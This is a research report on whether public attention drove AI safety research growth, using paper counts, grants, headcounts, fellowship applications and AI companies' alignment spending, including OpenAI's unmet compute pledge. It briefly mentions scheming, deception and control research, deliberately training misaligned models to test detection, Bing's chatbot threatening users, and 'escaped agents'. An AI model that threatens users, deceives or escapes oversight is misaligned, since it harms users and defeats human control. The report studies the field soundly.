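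The 2025 papers are better evidence of what happens after a peak. Researchers submitted them between October 2024 and May 2025, when political interest in safety was at its lowest, yet safety's share still rose by almost two percentage points. Conference research therefore doesn't need continued political attention. We would expect this rise if better models were driving the research, or if the 2023 surge had caused a lasting increase in academic work on safety.

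### Who wrote the extra papers

The three-conference count also records which safety papers had ties to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders. These ties were found by searching the authors' affiliations and the acknowledgements in each paper's full text, and a language model checked each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a tie, compared with 150 (16 percent) of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved.

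Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline. Across all years, about 600 of 2,300 papers (26 percent) had a tie to the dedicated field, so its share did fall, but less sharply than the first and last years suggest. The field's output grew thirtyfold over the period, but its share fell because the number of papers without a tie rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85 percent of the total increase. The search probably missed around a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share to only about 17 or 18 percent.

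Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the 2,328 safety papers, or about 5 percent. The next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. These counts may understate the effect of Open Philanthropy's funding. Much of the money probably went to policy institutes, training programmes and groups that publish elsewhere. It could also have influenced papers without an acknowledgement, for example by paying for early work that made a topic look promising to others.

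Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible direct funding from safety donors. They can respond to attention faster than a foundation can, because a professor needs no new grant to suggest a different project to a student. They also have a professional reason to work on safety, since ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Safety articles already had this advantage in ETO's earlier data, which ended in 2022, so academics would have had a reason to move into safety even without the news coverage.

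The same freedom lets university groups stop working on safety between one paper deadline and the next, whereas a researcher at a safety organisation would have to find another job. The counts have not yet fallen in any year, so it is unclear whether groups will leave this way. If they do, a fall in the number of papers might reflect fashions among researchers more than public concern.

### Which topics grew, and what came first

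The topic labels are less reliable than the totals. The table compares the three-conference count with Silva's, which covers more conferences but stops in 2025.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva, ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Training models to be aligned | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find flaws) | 286 | 422 |
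| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check) | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |

The topics closest to the warnings of 2023 are among the least common. Dangerous capabilities, deception, control and biological risk together make up 101 papers in the three-conference count, about 4 percent of the total, and 1.3 percent in Silva's count. Academics mostly chose subjects that suited downloadable models and standard tests, whereas we might expect them to choose these four topics if fear of extinction had brought most of them into safety. However, motives are hard to infer from topics, because someone afraid of deceptive AI might well work on interpretability in the hope of detecting deception.

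**Robustness** was the largest topic in the three-conference count from 2020 to 2022. Adversarial robustness means that a model keeps working when someone deliberately changes its input to fool it. In 2013 researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. This discovery clearly came before both money and public concern, and it gave academics a striking failure that they could reproduce with few resources and score with a number. Robustness's early lead is partly due to definitions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found more papers on noisy and unusual data than on any other risk, but "robust" was one of the three word stems in their search. Silva counted robustness in image models as reliability rather than safety, which probably explains much of the gap between 298 and 127.

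**Interpretability** overtook robustness in 2023, but preprint counts suggest that it did not benefit from that year's attention. In the 323-event database, papers on the inner workings of models rose 54 percent, from 81 in 2022 to 125 in 2023, while safety preprints as a whole more than doubled. The big increases came later, to 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. By then researchers had a popular new method, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to understand. Google DeepMind released a large set of these for anyone to use in July 2024. Here too the technical opportunity seems to have come first, although a search for the method's name will find more papers once the method exists.

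**Preference training**, the family of methods that includes RLHF, had its breakthrough in a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. The paper came out three months after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, too soon for that money to have started the work. Few people followed it up for years, and the database has only 25 preprints from 2021 and 43 from 2022. Then ChatGPT showed how useful the technique could be in a product, and the number rose to 275 in 2023 and 1,777 in 2025. Part of the rise came from direct preference optimisation, a simpler method from May 2023 that removed the need for a separate reward model. Commercial value and a simpler method explain this growth better than concern about risk does, so counting all these papers as alignment research would greatly exaggerate the field's growth.

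**Agent foundations**, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent would reason and choose, declined instead. It was central to alignment research in the early 2010s but produced only 27 of the 2,328 conference papers. Funding did not prevent the decline, as the topic's main home, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024 despite the large cryptocurrency gift three years earlier. Large neural networks had become the obvious route to powerful AI, and much of the theory offered little insight into them. Public attention may have hurt the topic by making communications look like a better use of the institute's time. Paper counts exaggerate the decline, because the institute had decided not to publish most of its work, as Juric and colleagues noted in 2020.

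**Dangerous-capability evaluations**, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon, offer the strongest case that public attention came before research. The database lists no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $96.7 million after that, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Most of the money came from new government institutes that grew out of the politics of 2023. But evaluators were already testing GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, so the research preceded the public money. The total also includes whole institute budgets, which pay for other work too.

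In **control** (keeping possibly misaligned models in check), a small group with ample donor funding influenced a government's agenda despite few conference papers on the topic. Redwood Research received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, and had worked out a formal agenda for control by 2023. Only nine papers on control appeared at the three conferences, but the British institute now lists it among its research areas.

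### Is interpretability really 37 times ahead of its funding?

The 323-event database includes a striking claim that interpretability has produced about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict. If true, it would be strong evidence that a topic can flourish with almost no dedicated money. The calculation divides a topic's preprints by the number expected from its grants:

papers ahead = preprints on the topic ÷ (grants for the topic × average preprints per dollar)

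The database lists only $1.04 million in grants for interpretability, so one missing grant can greatly change the multiple. At least one is missing, a $2.6 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2023. Adding it brings the total to $3.64 million and cuts the multiple from 36.9 to about 10.5 (36.9 × 1.04 ÷ 3.64), if the average for the whole field stays the same.

Redwood's grants cause another problem because the database lists them under control, although Redwood was also doing well-known interpretability work in 2022. If half of its $20.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and 2022 paid for the interpretability work, the multiple drops below 3.

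| Grants counted for interpretability | $ million | Papers ahead of funding by |
|---|---|---|
| As the database records them | 1.04 | 37 times |
| Plus the 2023 grant | 3.64 | 10.5 times |
| Plus half of Redwood's grants for 2021 and 2022 | 13.7 | 2.8 times |

The gap would close at about $38 million. The database also includes $83.6 million not assigned to any safety topic, some of which may have gone to interpretability. It itemises only 79 grants, averaging nearly $10 million, so it is bound to miss the modest grants to professors that suit this kind of research.

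Interpretability probably does produce more papers than its philanthropic funding would suggest, though by much less than a factor of 37. This doesn't mean the research is cheap, because it also has funding that doesn't appear in lists of grants. Universities pay many of the authors' salaries, AI companies employ large interpretability teams, and Goodfire, a start-up in the area, raised $50 million from investors.

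## Headcounts, hiring and training programmes

McAleese estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical staff doubled from about 300 to 600 full-time equivalents, which is growth of 26 percent a year. Non-technical staff, who work on policy, governance and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500, or 71 percent a year.

This gap could exist because the debates of 2023 created jobs mainly in policy and advocacy, or because McAleese counted different kinds of people in the two years.

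### How McAleese counted

McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) lists organisations and estimates how many full-time researchers each one had, based on staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and occasional questions to staff. The 2025 count used the same approach, with an AI search tool to help find organisations. McAleese calls the final number for each organisation an intuitive guess.

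The growth rate depends heavily on the starting figure. Other estimates from 2022 put the number of technical researchers at only 100 to 200. Starting from 150 instead of 300 would raise the growth rate for technical researchers from 26 to 59 percent a year.

McAleese also fitted curves to the 2025 data, which give lower growth rates of 21 percent a year for technical staff and about 30 percent for non-technical staff. These rates cover 2010 to 2025 rather than the last three years. McAleese also assumed that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it opened, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. This overstates past headcounts and understates growth. A reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people, compared with about 50 on the curve.

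In the 2022 post, shortly before ChatGPT came out, McAleese forecast that the number of technical staff would grow by 28 percent a year and reach 484 in 2025. The corrected count for 2025 was 604, a quarter higher. However, the forecast curve ran below McAleese's own count of 300 for 2022. Growth of 28 percent a year from 300 gives 629, slightly more than the corrected count. So technical staff grew roughly as fast after ChatGPT as McAleese had expected before it. Attention could still have mattered, since growth might otherwise have slowed after FTX collapsed.

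Both counts miss many people. An academic whose centre McAleese had listed at 10 FTE said its true number was about 18, and that several Chinese institutes were missing. The counts also omit company staff who split their time between safety and ordinary product work. In the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that academic numbers had grown faster than those at new dedicated organisations. The conference papers also suggest this, since most of the additional papers came from people with no visible tie to the dedicated field. By late 2026, the course provider BlueDot Impact put the total at "only a few thousand people".

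### Did policy jobs really grow faster?

Readers of the 2022 post thought its non-technical figure was, if anything, too high. One argued for about 55 people instead of 100, because several policy institutes on the list had few staff working on catastrophic risk. The 2025 count was more generous. It listed 25 FTE at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, up from about 5, though someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of the 25 were relevant. It also included 15 people each at AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mostly study harms that AI is already causing, whereas the 2022 post had defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk.

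Founding dates allow a fairer comparison because they divide a single list. On the 2025 non-technical list, 294 of the 489 people worked at organisations that already existed in 2022. If none of those organisations had grown, the non-technical field would have expanded by 18 percent a year. The same calculation for technical staff gives 16 or 17 percent. These rates are underestimates, since some of the older organisations grew, but the gap between 26 and 71 percent nearly disappears. The older policy organisations would have had to triple in size in three years to restore that gap.

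The kinds of organisation that created the new non-technical jobs give some support to the attention explanation. Of the 195 people at organisations that opened in 2023 or later, 85 worked for three government bodies: the European AI Office, the British institute and its American counterpart. Another 46 worked for advocacy groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI. But politics created technical jobs too. The British institute is the largest employer on the technical list, with 50 FTE, which is probably an undercount.

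Job advertisements show a similar lean towards policy. According to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), the careers charity 80,000 Hours posted an average of 63 AI roles a month on its job board in 2023 and 105 in 2024, while its postings for all causes rose by only about 6 percent. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high. But the charity moved AI policy to the top of its career rankings at about the same time, so its staff may simply have looked harder for those jobs.

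AI postings on the 80,000 Hours job board rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit. So hiring did not fall along with politicians' interest. Figures from after July 2026 are not comparable with earlier ones, because the board stopped listing most experienced roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change that month. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) gives faster progress in AI models as the reason.

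Policy hiring probably responded more to the public attention of 2023 than technical hiring did, but the figure of 71 percent a year greatly exaggerates the difference.

### Applications grew much faster than places

Public attention should affect course applications before it affects the number of places, because people can apply within a week of reading an alarming article, but extra places need funding and teachers.

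MATS is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months. It accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, according to *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), an essay from inside the programme. By summer 2025 the rate had fallen to 4.3 percent. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026.

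| Programme | Applications | Offers or places | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | 450 | 342 | 76% |
| MATS, summer 2022 | about 90 (implied) | about 31 | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | about 2,300 (implied) | about 100 | 4.3% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| Cooperative AI PhD fellowship, 2026 | 240 | 14 | 5.8% |

The implied application figures are the approximate number of places divided by the acceptance rate. If they are roughly right, applications to MATS rose more than twentyfold between 2022 and 2026, while places rose about fourfold. Nearly all of that growth came by summer 2025. Applications for summer 2026 closed on 18 January, too early to show any effect from the escaped agents or the election campaign. MATS also went from two programmes a year to three in 2026, so some people may have waited for the autumn one.

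In the 2026 round, 1,683 applicants chose the empirical research track and 445 chose policy and strategy, and they could choose more than one. The news had been full of jobs and data centres, but most of these applicants wanted to run experiments on models. (MATS has always been known for technical research, so people with other interests may have gone elsewhere.)

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes a smaller programme for doctoral students who study how AI systems interact, a subject few members of the public have heard of. The programme received 35 percent more applications in 2026 than in 2025.

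80,000 Hours publishes the longest run of yearly figures. They cover all its causes, not only AI.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for career advice | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Change from year before | +141% | +158% | +40% | +19% |
| Advice calls given | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Clicks on job advertisements | 221,906 | 431,602 | 781,381 | 961,519 |
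| Change from year before | +51% | +94% | +81% | +23% |

Applications to 80,000 Hours for advice grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, when AI risk was hardly in the news. They grew more slowly in 2023, even though the charity spent $4.8 million on online advertising and YouTube sponsorship between 2023 and mid-2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). Clicks rose by 81 percent in 2023, which fits the attention explanation a little better, but they had risen faster in 2022. The number of calls barely changed because the charity had a limited number of advisers. An applicant's chance of getting a call fell from about 25 percent in 2022 to 14 percent in 2024.

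BlueDot Impact could have grown a great deal in 2024 without any increase in public interest, because it had become able to run more courses, although the timing also fits a delayed response to attention. According to its *About us*, it trained 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and over 10,000 by 2026. (It is unclear which of these are yearly figures and which are running totals.) In 2022 its staff sorted applications by hand and struggled to find enough people to lead discussions. During 2023 they automated much of the work, and by the end of that year the same number of staff could start a new course every month instead of every four or five months. They then began paying people to lead several groups each.

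BlueDot raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, when politicians' interest was near its lowest. The Anthropic Fellows programme, which the company funded itself, also began in that period. Anthropic planned to match the first group with mentors in March 2025 for six months of full-time research, and more than 200 fellows have taken part since.

Hiring is limited by the supply of supervisors as well as by money. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who complained of too few senior people to supervise juniors. Each supervisor can take on only a limited number before quality suffers, so organisations with money to spare still hired very selectively. Public attention can quickly bring in more applications, but it can't produce experienced supervisors. MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026,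 which suggests that willing mentors are easier to find than suitable ones.

Some of the restraint was deliberate. *AI safety undervalues founders* criticises grantmakers for holding back the growth of new organisations, and says that an influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement because it would lower the field's quality. People who took that view would have kept the intake small even if many more people had wanted to join.

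### What brought people in

Surveys of entrants mostly record how people heard of a programme, a question that is easier to answer than why they care about AI risk. Adam Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports how applicants to one BlueDot course had heard of it, but not how many applied. About 51 percent came through a recommendation from friends, the effective altruism community, 80,000 Hours or similar sources, and only 8 percent through a search engine.

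Jones also found that traffic from Google had been "very stable for a year" before BlueDot improved its website in early 2024, even though attention to loss of control peaked during that year, 2023. Clicks from searches rose by 174 percent after the improvements. A badly built site might not have appeared in the results however many people were searching, so interest could have grown without reaching BlueDot. Still, the stable traffic is some evidence against the idea that public alarm led people directly into training.

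A recommendation may also be only the last step. Someone who read about Hinton's resignation from Google in the newspaper and then asked a friend what to do would count as a referral.

Before ChatGPT, newcomers usually knew something about AI safety already. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes a course with at least 62 students, in which 66 percent had read a book on the subject and 29 percent had finished an introductory course or reading group. A similar survey of a large 2024 or 2026 intake would show whether people now arrive with less background, as we'd expect if news coverage had brought them.

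People who run MATS and people who criticise it disagree about what motivates its fellows. One critic, replying to *AI safety undervalues founders*, claimed that half of recent fellows couldn't say why AI might threaten humanity's existence, and blamed the pull of well-paid industry jobs. The essay's author disagreed and said mentors' ratings of fellows had gone up. Neither offered a survey of motives. If the critic is even partly right, some of the growth in applications reflects the job market for machine-learning researchers more than concern about AI risk.

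### Organisations founded and closed

The 323-event database lists 24 foundings in 2024, the most of any year, and only 7 in 2025. Its makers warn that they covered recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, which would exaggerate the long-term rise. The drop in 2025 is probably due to incomplete data rather than fading attention. McAleese's two lists, finished in September 2025, contain almost the same numbers, 25 and 7. If the database drew on those lists, as the similar figures suggest, its 2025 count is missing several months, along with young organisations that nobody had noticed yet.

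McAleese's lists also separate technical from non-technical groups. The table leaves out one duplicate and one older institute that appears under 2024 only because it changed its mission.

| Year founded | Technical | Non-technical | Attention to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 2 | Low |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | Low |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 | High from March |
| 2024 | 15 | 10 | Cooling in politics |
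| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 | Political trough, then rising |

Almost as many technical groups started in 2022 as in 2024, and most of the 2022 groups started before ChatGPT was released. Non-technical groups became more common in 2023 and again in 2024, which is consistent with a response to the politics of those years. The numbers are very small, and a list compiled in 2025 will miss groups that opened in 2021 and soon closed.

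More groups don't necessarily mean more work, either, since many of the 2024 technical entries have one to five people. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written by someone hiring for the newly founded Apollo Research, reports enough good applicants there to start a handful of new organisations. In that account, founders were responding to a surplus of people who couldn't get jobs, and that surplus could have built up long before the organisations appeared.

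Closures are rarer. Of the 14 closures and changes of direction in the database's whole history, only three are closures: the FTX fund (2022), a safety team at OpenAI (2024) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2024).

Bostrom had founded the Oxford institute in 2005, and a good deal of the field's early thinking took place there. According to its closing statement, the institute closed because of growing administrative difficulties with the university's philosophy faculty. The faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. It therefore could not hire anyone during the greatest surge of public interest its subject had ever had. Donors would probably have been willing to keep it going, but the faculty prevented this for reasons that had little to do with public concern.

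### From first interest to a research job

A software engineer who decided to work on alignment after reading the extinction statement in May 2023 might not have started a first permanent job until spring 2025, nearly two years later, even if nobody turned the engineer down. An introductory course takes a few weeks once a place is available. MATS then expects evidence of research ability, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS's co-director, indicates that applicants need some finished research in practice. Producing it could take the engineer until early 2024. Applications close about five months before a summer programme starts, so the fellowship might run from June to August 2024. The extension that MATS offers some fellows lasts another six months or more.

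Someone who already does machine-learning research can move much faster, and a student who starts a doctorate takes far longer.

BlueDot's 2022 alignment course accepted 342 people, 18 of whom were already working on AI safety. Two years later, BlueDot found that 123 of the 342 were working on it more or less full-time. BlueDot thought that about 20 of the additional 105 would not have been doing so without the course, and that the course had helped the others start sooner or better prepared. If all 105 belong in McAleese's totals, they account for 15 percent of the field's growth from 2022 to 2025. They had applied to the course before ChatGPT was released, so their interest in AI safety predates the public attention of 2023.

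The delay can also hide an effect of attention. In this invented example, a field gains 100 new researchers a year. A burst of publicity in year 2 persuades another 100 people to retrain, and 20 of them arrive in year 3, 50 in year 4 and 30 in year 5.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI risk per month | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | – |
| New researchers | 100 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 130 |

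Publicity caused all of the increase in new researchers, but over the first four years their correlation with articles is about −0.48, which would suggest that publicity drives people away. Comparing each year's researchers with the articles of two years earlier gives a correlation of 0.98, but from only three pairs of numbers. Someone who didn't know the true delay could try several and pick whichever fit best.

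The real field has the same problem, with delays that vary from months to years. Staff growth in 2024 and 2025 could reflect the attention of 2023, the larger grants of 2022 or the release of better models. Headcounts alone can't separate these causes, because all three would add researchers in the same years. Applications are easier to interpret because they respond sooner, and the available counts were already growing quickly before 2023.

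Supervisors take even longer to develop. Most of the people who can train newcomers in 2026 entered the field before ChatGPT. Those who joined because of the 2023 warnings may not be ready to lead teams until late in the decade, so one burst of attention could limit or expand hiring twice, several years apart.

The people MATS interviewed expected AI agents to take over routine technical work within two to five years, so that they would need fewer juniors for it and more people with the judgement to direct the agents. The field could then do much more research without much growth in staff, and headcounts may become a less reliable measure of how much research it does.

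## What AI companies promised and what they spent

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after its chief executive signed the statement on extinction risk, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment. Ten months later, the company closed the team that was supposed to use it. Several people who knew the team's work said the team had never received close to that much.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company kept its alignment promise. The OpenAI case is an exception, which makes it the best available evidence on whether public attention changes what companies spend or only what they announce.

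### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person and then run it on a huge scale. Before trusting it, they would search it for bad behaviour and inspect its internal workings. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that their tests caught them. This work requires a lot of computing power, so the chips OpenAI promised mattered to the team at least as much as salaries did.

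OpenAI gave a technical reason for the team, saying that methods such as RLHF rely on people judging a model's answers and that people won't be able to judge the work of systems much smarter than they are. It also used the announcement to recruit machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, telling them "this is your time to make the switch!" A company recruiting that summer had good reason to look serious about a danger that was in the news. But Sutskever and Leike could have wanted the team without any headlines, and the release of GPT-4 in March could also have been a reason for it. The team wasn't entirely new. Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

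OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That amount was based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total as it acquired more chips. It is also unclear how much the team should have received each year. In this invented example, OpenAI starts with 100 units of computing power and doubles its total every year.

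| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Alignment gets 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Alignment gets 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| Alignment gets 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% |

All three versions fit the wording, and in two of them alignment never gets more than 5 percent of the company's computing power. OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work by teams other than the new one toward the promise.

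### What the team received

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in *Fortune*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said the team got its computing power through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent of what the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

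One of the sources also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, and offered roughly the three readings in the table. A team that received 5 percent a year could still be described as getting "nowhere near 20 percent". The interviews are therefore stronger evidence that the team was short of computing power than that OpenAI broke the pledge on every reading. After resigning, Leike publicly confirmed the shortage, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

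Five of the sources said that the problem got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then regretted it. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, OpenAI's main alignment team got less support after one of the biggest bursts of public attention in the company's history, because Sutskever had lost the fight inside the company.

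Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. It did not answer *Fortune*'s request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had already replied to Leike on social media, thanking him and saying that safety work had to increase with the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on rigorous testing of models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Such testing helps a company release its next product, whereas the disbanded team had worked on systems that did not exist yet.

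Public attention may have produced the promise but not the spending. The pledge came at the height of the 2023 warnings, when it would do most for the company's reputation. Outsiders couldn't see the quarterly decisions about chips, so managers could refuse a request without any public reaction. But the dates fit equally well with another explanation, that Sutskever's convictions produced the pledge and his fall undid it. Neither explanation suggests that public attention protected the budget.

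The closure also makes the loss to the field as a whole look larger than it was. Delaney and colleagues noted that year that Leike had gone to Anthropic to continue similar research. Some of the others may have kept working on safety inside OpenAI.

### Other OpenAI teams, and a team that only sounds like one

OpenAI also closed its AGI readiness team in 2024. According to the AI news site NeuronFeed, former team member Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had been "very research-focused" in 2021 and had become more like a product business. Campbell was under oath, though in a case brought by a competitor.

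OpenAI's closure of its mission alignment team in early 2026 is poor evidence that the decline continued. OpenAI had set the team up in September 2024 to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that its seven employees moved to other teams, while its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". A company spokesperson called the team a support unit that explained OpenAI's purpose, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation, with the staff doing similar work elsewhere. Because the team's "alignment" meant keeping the company in line with its mission, a count of alignment researchers shouldn't include these seven people.

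OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). Britain's safety institute started its largest alignment fund after a similar change in wording, so OpenAI's edit alone is weak evidence about research.

### Responsible-AI teams at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft

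Several large technology companies built AI ethics teams in the late 2010s and early 2020s, when critics were attacking the companies over biased software and the spread of harmful content. Facebook, now Meta, expanded this work after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data. Twitter announced a programme on responsible machine learning in 2021, months after users showed that its photo-cropping tool seemed to prefer white faces. These teams mostly studied fairness and social harm rather than alignment, but they are a useful contrast because public criticism clearly helped to create them.

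| Company and team | What happened | Size | Reason or reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, responsible innovation | Disbanded, September 2022 | About two dozen | Most would do similar work elsewhere in the company |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Nearly all dismissed, November 2022 | One member kept | New owner Elon Musk cut about half of all staff, citing losses of over $4 million a day |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Cut in October 2022, closed in March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, then about 7 | Part of wider changes and job cuts; a separate Office of Responsible AI remained |
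| Meta, responsible AI | Split up, November 2023 | Not public | Most members moved to generative AI products |

Money and management explain most of these cuts. Interest rates had risen, technology companies were laying off tens of thousands of people, and Twitter had a new owner. Microsoft closed its team the same month GPT-4 came out, while rushing to add OpenAI's models to its products. The cuts came while public interest in AI was rising steeply and the problem of biased software was still unsolved.

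A team set up to answer a company's critics is therefore easy to cut when money gets tight or leaders change, even if the critics are still there. The same could happen to alignment teams. But the table lists only teams that closed, which newspapers report, and omits any that quietly survived. Meta and Microsoft also kept some of the people and the work, so less research was probably lost than the closures suggest.

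Company papers show the same pattern. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies with six American universities and found that, by 2025, only the universities were still giving attention to the ethics and bias of generative AI.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

No regular public figures exist for OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's alignment budgets, alignment staff or the share of computing power they give to alignment, so outsiders have to piece together estimates from occasional remarks and papers.

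Google DeepMind has at least given growth rates. In August 2024 the leaders of its main team for technical work on AGI safety wrote that the team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. That is about 90 percent in twenty months, and the growth continued well into the period when politicians were losing interest. But the percentages don't show how much research this was, since growing from 10 people to 19 is the same rate as growing from 100 to 190. McAleese's outside estimate for 2025 was 30 full-time researchers.

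The clearest dated evidence for Anthropic is its published work. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024. Nineteen were about interpretability, and Anthropic wrote at least 12 of those. Better interpretability is hard to sell to the public, and they suspected that Anthropic's focus on it came more from the company's own history and values than from incentives that all companies share.

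The number of papers a company publishes is an unreliable measure of its research effort, because it can keep results to itself. It may want to hide a useful technique from competitors or a defence from attackers, or its staff may not get round to writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found signs that both companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. The company may have held papers back for competitive reasons, and it had also taken over responsibility for Google's Gemini models. Its alignment leaders reported rapid hiring in the same year that its overall output of papers fell.

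Even if the companies published their spending, measuring how much went to alignment would require a definition of the term. Making a chatbot follow instructions is alignment in the ordinary sense, and every company that sells a chatbot pays for that work. A company could report an enormous alignment budget if it counted all such work, but might report a tiny one if it counted only research on much more capable future systems. OpenAI was unusually clear on this point in its 2023 pledge, saying that the new team's work would be in addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer.

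### Which research pays for itself

Delaney and colleagues sorted the 80 papers by topic and asked how strongly reputation, regulation and usefulness would motivate a company to study each topic. The table summarizes their reasoning.

| Topic | Papers | Would it improve the product? | Other reasons for or against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Yes, often quickly | Fewer offensive answers |
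| Interpretability | 19 | Perhaps, indirectly | Attracts technical recruits more than customers |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes, for high-stakes uses | Avoids embarrassing failures |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Somewhat | Regulators increasingly require them |
| Power-seeking | 3 | It could make AI agents less capable | Mostly a danger of future systems |
| Honesty | 3 | Yes, fewer false answers | Builds trust |
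| Safety by design | 2 | Not soon | Speculative and slow |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little | Could alarm the public and create legal risk |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Yes, as agents spread | Hard to say who is to blame for a failure |
| Control | 0 | Only by making riskier models usable | Implies that the company distrusts its own model |

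The four largest topics make up 69 of the 80 papers, and each gives a company something it can use or show to regulators or recruits.

Training on human feedback is the clearest case of research that companies would have continued without open letters. After only its first stage of training, a language model continues a piece of text in whatever way seems likely, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Training on people's preferences teaches it to treat the text as a request and answer it, and few people would pay much for a chatbot that didn't do this.

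Even within this topic, companies have a commercial reason for only some of the work. In a method called debate, two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, so that the judge can assess questions too hard to answer alone. Debate might be essential for supervising systems smarter than people. In 2024, however, it did not improve any product on sale, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer techniques with a quicker return.

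In robustness work, commercial need is hard to separate from public attention. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company's engineers had reason to fix it both because it was faulty and because it was getting bad press. But this kind of attention follows visible failures and does little for research on failures that nobody has seen yet.

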